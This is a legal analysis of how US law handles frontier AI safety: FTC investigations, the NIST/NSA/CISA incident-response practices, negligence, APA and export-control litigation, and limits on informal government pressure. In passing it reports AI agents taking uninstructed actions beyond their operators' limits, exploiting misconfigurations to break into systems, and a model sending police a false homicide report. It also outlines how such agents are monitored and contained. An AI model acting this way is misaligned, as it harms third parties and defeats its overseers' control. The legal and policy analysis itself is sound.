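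On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had not announced formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators are comparing the companies' claims with their conduct, though the FTC has not named any claim it considers false.

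An investigation can be a practical sanction even if it finds no wrongdoing. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

Andrew Ferguson, who as FTC chairman can take the signatories to court, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the AI policy task force that Trump created in October. The task force has told AI companies that reporting safety incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relies on other outlets' reporting, found no mention of how officials would monitor compliance or punish companies that fail to report.

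The inquiry also covers unfair practices, which the FTC can challenge without showing that a company broke a promise. It must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Non-binding guidance can help the FTC in such cases. After hackers stole hotel guests' card details from Wyndham's computers, the company argued that it had no fair warning of what security the law required. In 2015 the Third Circuit rejected this argument, partly because the FTC had published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against several of Wyndham's alleged practices.

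The FTC then needs an order that a court can enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order because its requirement to run a reasonable data security programme was too vague. An order that listed particular safeguards for AI agents would have a better chance of being upheld.

### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

People harmed by a model have often never read its developer's promises. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report, and the police could hardly claim that Anthropic's advertising had misled them. Negligence law fits such cases better. A plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

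Courts judge whether a company acted reasonably partly by what experts recommended and what other companies did. A jury may infer from a published practice that the danger was known and that a precaution was available, but it may not find a company negligent merely for departing from the practice. American courts generally reserve automatic findings of negligence for breaches of statutes and binding regulations.

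Following the practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Courts are similarly cautious about a company's own safety rules. They usually let the jury see the rules but do not treat them as the legal standard, because doing so would make a company easier to sue if it set itself stricter rules than its rivals.

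The Accord says little about what careful engineering looks like, because "robust" controls could mean almost anything. It is better evidence that six leading companies thought a developer should have an internal checking team and an outside auditor. A jury could reasonably count the Accord against a signatory that had neither. The signatories wrote that "every company" is responsible for developing its technology safely, but a court should hesitate to hold a ten-person start-up to a standard based on what Google can afford.

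### The ten practices on AI incidents

Three agencies published far more detailed guidance on 16 October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

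| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence; shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. The definition excludes an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions. Ferguson told Reuters in September that the logs of recent incidents showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he was right, some of those events may not be control incidents, but the companies would find it harder to blame the model.

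Frances Green, a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, predicts in The National Law Review that the practices will become the benchmark for reasonable design and deployment. She also expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Both predictions concern a document that was only seven weeks old in early December.

Suppose that in 2027 a developer tests an agent on machines that its staff wrongly believe are offline, and the agent breaks into a small software company. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by a security company executive, attributes some of Anthropic's incidents to a misunderstanding of this kind. The agencies advise developers to let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations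 and vulnerabilities". The developer could therefore hardly argue that nobody foresaw the break-in.

It could still argue that it had used a different but equally good precaution. The software company would also have to prove that the gateway would have stopped the agent. In many states it would struggle to recover a purely financial loss through negligence law.

Following the practices may produce the missing proof of causation. Before restarting an agent, developers should check that their new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the controls catch the incident in the replay, that would suggest they could have prevented the harm. Federal evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but many courts admit the investigation that led to the repairs. Green advises companies to run such investigations under a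 lawyer's direction where appropriate, so they can keep the results confidential.

For the incidents of July 2026, the practices are weaker evidence because the agencies had not yet published them. But the practices build on earlier NIST cybersecurity guidance, which a victim could cite directly.

A developer could also follow all ten and still be careless. The TechRadar article argues that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Its author sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but a jury could accept the point if careful companies already monitored those accounts.

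### Whether liability discourages specific promises

A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise nothing specific, to avoid liability for deception. A pledge to test every model for 30 days can be broken, but a pledge to take safety seriously probably cannot. If every developer followed this advice, the threat of enforcement would leave the public with less information and the FTC with no promises it could enforce.

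The Accord's vague wording fits this argument, as does the promise only to "aim" for a board meeting. O'Brien and Miller reported in 2023 that similar voluntary commitments obtained by the Biden White House did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop contacted 16 signatories for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and only some explicitly said they would keep their commitments. But there are possible explanations other than fear of the FTC. Six rivals can agree more easily on a vague page than on a detailed one, and in 2024 companies had an obvious political reason not to praise the outgoing president's programme.

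The December milestones are the best evidence that pressure still leads companies to make promises. OpenAI agreed to new dates even though the FTC had already demanded documents and testimony and eight states were suing the company over its safety claims, which suggests that legal risk was not decisive. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, also agreed.

Even so, the firmest milestones concern hiring and paperwork, which a company can complete without making its models safer. Liability probably affects what companies promise more than how many promises they make, by steering them towards steps they control and away from results they can't guarantee. Companies can also advertise what they have already done. In November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their recent voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models when they called for stricter rules, according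 to Grande (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. A claim about a past pause could be deceptive if false, but it doesn't commit the company to pause again.

Legislators can prevent developers from avoiding deception claims through silence by requiring them to publish their safety plans. Several states now require such plans or reports of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. Silence is also a poor defence to negligence, because a victim can cite the agencies' ten practices even if the developer never promised to follow them.

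## When an American court will hear a challenge to guidance

A developer that objects to guidance can sue the government rather than wait to be sued. Most such suits rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that also sets out how agencies make rules. Before a judge considers whether the guidance is lawful, the challenger must show that it suffered a real injury, that an agency caused the injury, that the agency's action was final, and that the dispute is neither premature nor over. Export law removes most of the APA's protection. Two lawsuits were filed in 2026 over the government's control of AI releases, but by early November neither had produced a ruling on whether that control was legal.

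### Who can sue, and whom

A challenger needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A company plainly has standing if an agency has blocked its product. Standing is harder to show when a president has only given orders to his own officials.

In August 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that California and 23 other states had no standing to challenge President Trump's order telling officials to compile lists of voters eligible for postal ballots. The justices reasoned that the order "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch", and that any injury would come from what officials might do later (Otto, 2026, *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules*). Justices Sotomayor and Kagan objected that the ruling "merely postpones adjudication". Executive Order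 14409 also instructs only officials, so a developer that sued over the order itself would probably lose for the same reason. It would have to wait until an agency acted under the order.

A company can sometimes sue over a burden the government puts on someone else. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California emission rules that bound only carmakers. The Supreme Court let them sue because a shift to electric cars would predictably cut their sales. An AI company's customers can make a similar argument if a government order leads the company to stop serving them.

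The APA also applies only to an "agency", and the President is not one. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees living abroad. The department reported its figures to the President, who sent them to Congress. The Supreme Court held that the final decision was the President's, so the state could not use the APA. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it ruled the same way against people trying to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. A commission had recommended the closure, but the recommendation had no effect until the President approved it. The Court added that judges cannot review how a president uses discretion given to him by statute.

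A White House could therefore make a decision about AI harder to challenge by having the President make it himself. Courts can still stop the officials who carry out an unlawful order, as the D.C. Circuit did with President Clinton's rule on replacing striking workers.

White House offices are difficult to classify. One that only advises the President is not an agency, but one with its own authority usually is. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, wants the voluntary framework published. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is an agency, and cites the office's own proposed rules for handling records requests.

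Officials who fall outside the APA may still be sued. In a preliminary ruling in 2026, Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep complying with the Presidential Records Act, after the Justice Department had advised that the Act was unconstitutional. He thought the challengers might have no claim against the Justice Department and the National Archives, partly because neither had taken final action. But Law & Crime's *Judge blocks Trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reports that he found they could probably sue the White House without the APA, because its new records guidance relied on the President's constitutional powers rather than a statute. A developer could try the same argument if officials defended the frontier review as an exercise of the President's own powers.

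### Final agency action

The test for final agency action comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged a wildlife agency's opinion on how much water a federal project should leave for two endangered species of fish. The Supreme Court held that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a draft doesn't count, and must also determine someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The opinion was formally only advice to the agency that ran the project, but it had legal consequences because following its terms protected that agency from liability for harming the fish.

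*Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016) applied the test to a company that wanted to dig peat in Minnesota. The Corps determined that the land contained waters protected by federal law. This determination did not order the company to do anything, but it denied the company a legal benefit, because the opposite finding would have protected it from government enforcement for five years. The Court held that the company could sue without first risking fines of up to $37,500 a day by digging without a permit, or spending heavily on a permit it might not need.

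Pressure without such a legal consequence is usually not enough for a court to review guidance. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), coal companies challenged guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on permits for mines in Appalachia. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, accepted that companies might feel they had to conform to get a permit, but held that the guidance was not final because the officials who issued permits were legally free to ignore it. A company could sue if it was later refused a permit.

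The Fifth Circuit has been more willing to hear such challenges. In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), it heard a challenge to guidance on when employers may reject applicants with criminal records. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could not impose penalties itself, but the guidance bound the agency's staff and set out how employers could avoid a finding of discrimination. The judges still relied on a legal effect, not on how worried employers were.

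The test excludes much of the pressure that Parrillo found. A bank that follows a suggestion in order to stay on good terms with its examiner has changed its behaviour, but its legal position is the same. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because if every influential agency letter could lead to a lawsuit, officials would probably give less of the advice that companies often want.

### Telling guidance from a disguised rule

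An agency can issue policy statements and interpretations of the law without inviting public comment, but it cannot avoid the comment process by putting a binding rule in a document it calls guidance.

*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) is the best-known example. In a guidance document, the EPA had told state officials to require more pollution monitoring when issuing permits to factories and power stations. The document's last paragraph described it as guidance only, creating no enforceable rights. The D.C. Circuit called this paragraph boilerplate. The rest of the document read like orders, and the EPA's regional offices were using it to tell states what their permits had to contain. The court held that a document is binding for practical purposes if the agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to think their permits will be invalid unless they comply.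 Because the EPA had not invited public comment, the court set the whole document aside.

Kavanaugh's later ruling seems to conflict with this, since mining companies also wanted permits, but officials in that case had more discretion. The mining guidance did not bind the people deciding on permits, whereas EPA headquarters had left officials in the earlier case little choice about monitoring. A challenger therefore needs evidence of how an agency uses its document as well as the text. A record of officials rejecting every company that departs from the guidance could be strong evidence, though a single refusal would prove little.

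Finality and rulemaking are separate questions. The D.C. Circuit treated them as one in *Appalachian Power* but distinguished them in 2019. An order to one company, for example, can be final without being a rule.

If a court finds that guidance is a disguised rule, the agency can usually propose it as a rule and take comments. Doing so fixes only the procedure, so it would not save guidance on a subject where the agency has no statutory power to make rules.

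### The leveraged lending guidance

Bank supervision shows that guidance can have a large effect without a court ruling on it. In March 2013 three American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. They warned that total debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation "raises concerns" in most industries, although no statute or regulation set that limit.

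The regulators gave the guidance force through bank examinations. An examiner who thinks a bank takes too much risk can criticise its loans in a confidential report, demand changes or lower its rating. A lower rating can make it harder for the bank to buy another bank. After banks kept making loans above the figure, the regulators published a clarification in November 2014 and pressed individual banks more firmly. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that the most closely supervised banks had cut back the most. Nonbank lenders took some of the business, partly with money borrowed from banks.

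No bank appears to have challenged the guidance in court. A bank that sued would have been taking on the regulators who examined its books every year, over a document that was officially non-binding.

Senator Pat Toomey challenged the guidance another way. He asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can reject them by a simple majority in each house if the president agrees. In October 2017 the GAO said that the guidance was a rule, which meant the regulators should have sent it to Congress but had not. The Act's definition covers policy statements as well as binding rules, so the GAO had not found that the regulators needed to take public comments.

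The guidance survived in a weaker form. In 2018 the regulators stated that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they would not take enforcement action over breaches of it. They put this policy into regulations in 2021. Two of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew the lending guidance in December 2025 because they thought it had been too restrictive and had pushed loans towards lenders they did not supervise. The Federal Reserve did not join them at the time.

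A member of Congress could ask the GAO the same question about the frontier review, but the GAO would need to see the text. The framework might also fall outside the Act if agency records show that it applies only to named companies.

### The export-control exclusion

Unlike the leveraged lending regulators, the Commerce Department is mostly exempt from the APA when it controls exports. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, except in some penalty proceedings. Anthropic therefore could not have used the APA to argue that the letter of 12 June was arbitrary or that the department should have invited comments first.

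In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended repealing the version of this exemption in an earlier export law. It accepted that exports were a sensitive subject but thought judges could review the department's decisions under the usual standards, with some safeguards. Congress kept the exemption when it passed the current Act in 2018.

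A challenger can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how difficult this is to prove. The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company because of alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the Act did not let the department punish human rights abuses. Katsas (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit four years before he upheld Anthropic's exclusion, required the company to show that the department had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit on its powers, and not just misread the statute. The court upheld the refusal of an injunction, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment (2022) reported.

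The Supreme Court made the standard no easier to meet in a 2025 case about a nuclear waste site. It called such a claim a "Hail Mary pass", a phrase Kavanaugh had used on the D.C. Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*. The ruling may also limit this kind of review of other agencies, according to at least two legal experts interviewed in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025).

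The argument that using Fable remotely is not an "export" is good but might fail this test, because a judge could agree with it and still find that the department had adopted a debatable reading of the rules rather than broken a clear prohibition. A worldwide restriction based on a rule for specified countries is easier to attack, because the list of countries is a definite limit. But attacking the restriction on that ground would not defeat the letter's other legal basis, the power to control emerging technology.

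Constitutional claims are more likely to survive, because courts won't treat them as barred unless Congress has said so very clearly. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the statute barred judicial review of his decision. The D.C. Circuit still held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. A developer could make the same argument about a letter that gave no facts, but it would first need to show that the government had taken away something it had a right to. If it won, it would get an explanation and a hearing, but the department could then impose the same control again.

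The APA separately exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public comment. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that efforts to control the movement of goods, services and technology across the border were foreign affairs functions. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) thought judges would decide for themselves whether the exemption applied. The declaration changed little for export rules, which were already exempt, but other agencies involved in the AI review could rely on it.

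### Classified standards and disclaimers

A developer would struggle to explain why the NSA's designation of its model is wrong, because the test is classified. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) doubts that even developers will learn their models' scores if their staff lack security clearances. She accepts that publishing the test would show adversaries what the government can and cannot detect.

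Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they also need a legal standard to apply. The APA does not allow judicial review of decisions that the law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. No statute says what makes a model "covered", and the executive order gives the NSA director no public criteria, so the government could argue that a court has no standard for reviewing his decision.

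Officials could reduce the problem by publishing a threshold for review while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, points out that export rules have had published thresholds for decades, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. With a published threshold for AI, a company would know whether to expect a review, and a judge would have something to check. But skill at breaking into computers is harder to measure than key length.

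The clause in Executive Order 14409 that denies everyone enforceable rights does not prevent a developer from suing under the APA or the Constitution, because a president cannot repeal either by order. It only bars suits to enforce the order itself, such as one claiming that officials kept a model for 40 days instead of 30. In *Appalachian Power*, the court set aside the EPA's guidance even though it contained a similar sentence.

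Many disputes never get as far as these arguments. De Mooy suggests that AI companies have probably decided that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. Anthropic had the clearest injury in June 2026 but did not sue over the export order. CNA reported that when Anthropic was asked on 23 June about a customer's lawsuit against the order, it referred to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, so it was willing to litigate, but it probably thought negotiation would be quicker.

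### Legion's suit over the export order

That customer was Legion LegalTech, a small Californian company that makes software for lawyers. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, its founder, Rothrock (2026), described discovering that Fable had disappeared while he was working, with four large projects under way. All of Legion's other developers were based in Canada, and the order did not distinguish between citizens of allied and enemy countries. It also gave customers no way to ask for their access back.

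Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set aside the order and to suspend it in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the sanctions statute protects from control, as the Harvard Law Review essay noted. That protection is the kind of clear prohibition that an *ultra vires* claim needs, but it limits only powers under the sanctions statute, and Lutnick had cited export law.

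Legion's standing was reasonably strong. It had lost a service it paid for, and Anthropic restored the service when the order ended. The order applied only to foreigners, so the government could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. But Legion had Canadian staff, and Anthropic's choice was a predictable result of an order that threatened criminal penalties for mistakes.

The court never had to decide, because the government withdrew the order on 30 June, a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case. Sawicki (2026) reported this on 7 July.

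Legion might have been able to continue. A case does not automatically become moot when the government stops the challenged action after being sued. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and said that it would not put him back on based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed his case to continue because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same reasons. Kessler's remark in July that his bureau still had "tools at our disposal" would have helped Legion make a similar argument. But Lutnick had tied the end of the controls to new safeguards and promises from Anthropic, which made a repeat of the same order less likely. Legion was a small company and had its access back, so it may not have thought another year of legal fees was worthwhile.

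### Protect Democracy's suit for the records

Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks records and does not ask a court to strike anything down. The group requested the framework and related records on 7 August 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for documents, and sued four agencies on 1 September. It doesn't need to show final agency action, because an agency's failure to hand over records is grounds for a suit. The export exclusion does not exempt the Commerce Department from FOIA either, because the APA sections listed in section 4821 do not include section 552, which contains FOIA.

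Protect Democracy argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". For example, the framework's text would show whether it includes instructions for officials when a company refuses, which would help a challenger prove that the framework is binding. Rothrock supported the suit because he could not tell whether to build on a model that might become unavailable or pay for a backup.

The group asked the court to order the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, its lawyers, Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026), argued that Trump's order made only the benchmarking secret. An official had also told reporters in August that the White House would not necessarily broadcast information "just because things are unclassified". But the White House said some of the tests could contain classified information,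 according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies and released nothing, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site that examined the government's letter and its list of withheld documents. They came to 30 records and 60 pages:

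| Record | Pages | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | national security; cybersecurity law; internal deliberation or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | national security; cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

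Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November.

Some of the government's reasons for withholding the documents are stronger than others. The national security exemption covers only properly classified documents, so ONCD will have to explain why it applies to a framework that an official called unclassified in August. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter conditions. The exemption for internal deliberation fits the draft order much better than the finished framework, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies cannot use it to hide the policies they actually apply. The framework is also harder to call internal if officials gave it to AI companies, as Protect Democracy alleges. The partners' names are the easiest to withhold, because they came from the companies' confidential customer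 lists.

Bot Mutiny describes the 28 messages on the list of withheld records as telling AI companies which partners the government had "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first is dated the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The list suggests that companies proposed customers and officials approved them, though it does not show whether officials ever rejected one. When asked for the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to the draft order and identified no statute.

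### Taking the voluntary framework to court

Suppose that in spring 2027 a developer finishes a model and the NSA's director designates it as covered. The developer gives the government its 30 days. Officials then ask it to wait another six weeks while trusted partners use the model, and one official mentions what happened to Fable. The developer delays the launch, loses sales to a competitor and sues.

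The developer has lost money, but the government will say the developer chose to wait. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court refused standing to people who had spent money to avoid surveillance that might never have happened. The developer's case is stronger because an official made the threat directly and the Commerce Department has carried out a similar threat before. The developer would probably have standing, particularly if it kept a record of the conversation.

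The NSA and the Commerce Department are agencies under the APA. If the request came from a White House adviser, or the President had personally decided on the delay, the developer would have to identify an underlying agency decision to challenge or sue without relying on the APA.

The suit would most likely fail for lack of final agency action. The designation is complete, which meets the first condition in *Bennett v. Spear*, but neither it nor the request for six more weeks takes away the developer's right to release the model the next morning. The developer would point to Kessler's testimony and the official's remark, but judges in Washington would probably answer, as Kavanaugh did to the mining companies, that feeling pressure is not a legal consequence.

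The framework's unpublished text could change that answer. If it guarantees that a company which completes the review will not face an export restriction, then a company that refuses loses a legal protection, as in *Hawkes*. If it directs the Commerce Department to restrict any covered model whose developer skips the review, the developer could rely on *Appalachian Power*. A participating developer may know whether either term exists, but an outside critic does not.

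The government would also argue that the suit is premature because the Commerce Department has not yet restricted anything. But once the department imposes a restriction by sending an "is informed" letter, export law mostly removes the developer's APA claim.

If the developer overcame these obstacles, it could argue that the framework is a disguised rule issued without public comment. The APA's exemption for military functions might cover the NSA's part, since the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, but it is a poor fit for a request to delay sales to civilian customers such as American accountants. The case would not necessarily become moot when the model went on sale, because courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur between the same parties. A frontier developer releases several models a year, so the same dispute could arise again.

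A security company left off the list of trusted partners could show that a competitor got the model six weeks earlier, but no law entitles the company to the model, and the developer may never have proposed the company as a partner. The company would need the emails that the government is withholding to find out who excluded it.

The developer's best chance is a claim that does not depend on the APA. In *Trudeau v. FTC* (2006), the D.C. Circuit considered a constitutional challenge to an agency's press release without requiring final agency action, although the challenger lost. If the official's remark about Fable amounted to an unconstitutional threat, the developer could sue over it before any letter arrived.

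## Limits of authority and free speech on informal pressure in the United States

A developer that gets a hearing still has to show that the government broke the law. It can argue that officials lacked authority to act, or that they used their power to suppress speech. The authority argument is much stronger against a compulsory review of AI models than against a polite request. The free speech argument can also work against a request, but only if officials backed it with a threat and were trying to suppress speech.

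### The President's need for a source of power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that a national steel strike would stop weapons production. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of steel mills to avert a strike. Justice Black held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in such emergencies. Another statute let the government take property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming"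 for the crisis. Black also held that command of the armed forces did not give the president power to settle labour disputes at home.

Lawyers often cite Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts a president's actions by what Congress has done. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises the opinion as holding that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A "zone of twilight" lies between the two, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson thought Truman had acted against Congress's wishes. He would have given a president wide latitude to use the armed forces against the outside world, but not in an economic dispute at home.

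A compulsory review of AI models would probably fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither required nor rejected one. The President's position would be weaker if Congress voted down a review and officials enforced it anyway. Jackson's distinction helps the government justify part of the NSA's work, since checking whether a model could break into military networks is close to ordinary defence, but it doesn't help much to justify telling an American company to delay sales to American accountants.

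### Major questions and the tariff ruling

The government could instead claim authority under an older, broadly worded statute. But under the major questions doctrine, Congress must have clearly authorised any decision of great economic or political importance, so vague wording is not enough. The Fifth Circuit used this doctrine against President Biden's vaccine rule.

The Supreme Court divided over this doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared national emergencies and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main American sanctions statute, which lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency. Six justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts explained that tariffs are taxes, that when Congress lets a president impose them it says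 so expressly, and that no earlier president had found this power in the Act.

Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in applying the major questions doctrine. The three rejected an exception for emergencies, quoting Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". They also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because presidents have no peacetime power of their own to impose them. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, arguing that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

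These votes give the government a reason to present any compulsory AI review as a matter of foreign affairs. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have applied the doctrine in domestic cases, including the 2022 ruling against a federal plan to move power generation away from coal. Six justices could therefore require clear authorisation from Congress for a purely domestic licence for AI models. Only three might require it for an export control, although the others would still ask whether the statute's words covered the control.

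The tariff ruling gives developers little help in challenging ordinary export restrictions. The 1977 Act lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exports in which foreigners have an interest, and the Supreme Court distinguished blocking a transaction from raising revenue. The majority's historical argument is more useful to them, because it treated earlier presidents' failure to find a tariff power in the Act as strong evidence that none existed. A similar argument could be made against Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, which relied partly on a power that his department had reportedly never used. That argument would be weaker, because the power dated only from 2018 and had gone unused for eight years rather than fifty.

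Five months before the ruling, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, had concluded that only Congress could create a system for approving AI models. They were certain that such a system would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They also considered the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration had invoked in its 2023 order on AI, an order nobody challenged before Trump revoked it. The Act lets a president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and collect information from companies, but Mark and Scher think Congress wrote it to increase supplies, not to hold products back. On their reading, the Act fits Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic supply Claude better than it fits delaying a release. Their conclusion is more persuasive because they think government approval of models is sound policy and would presumably have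 liked to find existing authority for it.

### Why a request needs no authority and a threat may

Officials don't need a statute to ask a company for something, because a request doesn't change the company's legal rights. Truman, for example, could lawfully have telephoned the steel companies and urged them to settle.

If an official needs legal authority to take an action, he also needs it to threaten that action. A Commerce Department official who warns a developer that its next model will need an export licence because a foreign intelligence service is using the current one is describing a lawful use of the department's power. But if he says the model will need a licence because the developer skipped the voluntary review, he is using export law to enforce a requirement that Congress never made. The developer's objection to the second warning is good in principle but hard to prove, because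 the department could mention only the intelligence service in its letter even if the skipped review was the real reason.

### When advice becomes coercion

A company can challenge informal pressure on free speech grounds without proving that the official lacked authority. In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to warn the public about books that might corrupt the young. The commission could not ban or seize anything. It sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable for readers under 18, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. One large wholesaler withdrew the listed books. The police also received the lists, and an officer usually visited him after a list arrived to ask what he had done about it.

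In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), four publishers challenged a Rhode Island commission that sent notices to a book wholesaler listing titles it considered objectionable for minors. The state replied that the commission only gave advice. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful censorship. The wholesaler had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so he had not stopped selling the books voluntarily.

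The evidence in the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) included guidance letters from Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that oversees insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London in February 2018, less than two weeks after a school shooting in Florida. According to the NRA, she told them that her department would be less interested in unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she published guidance that "encouraged" insurers and banks to review their links with the NRA. Lloyd's agreed to cut back its business with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later paid fines and promised not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance, even if it was lawful.

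All nine justices held that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, if the allegations were true. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, which some of its policies had broken, but she could not use that enforcement to punish its advocacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as the distinction between trying to "convince" and trying to "coerce". In 2025, however, the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

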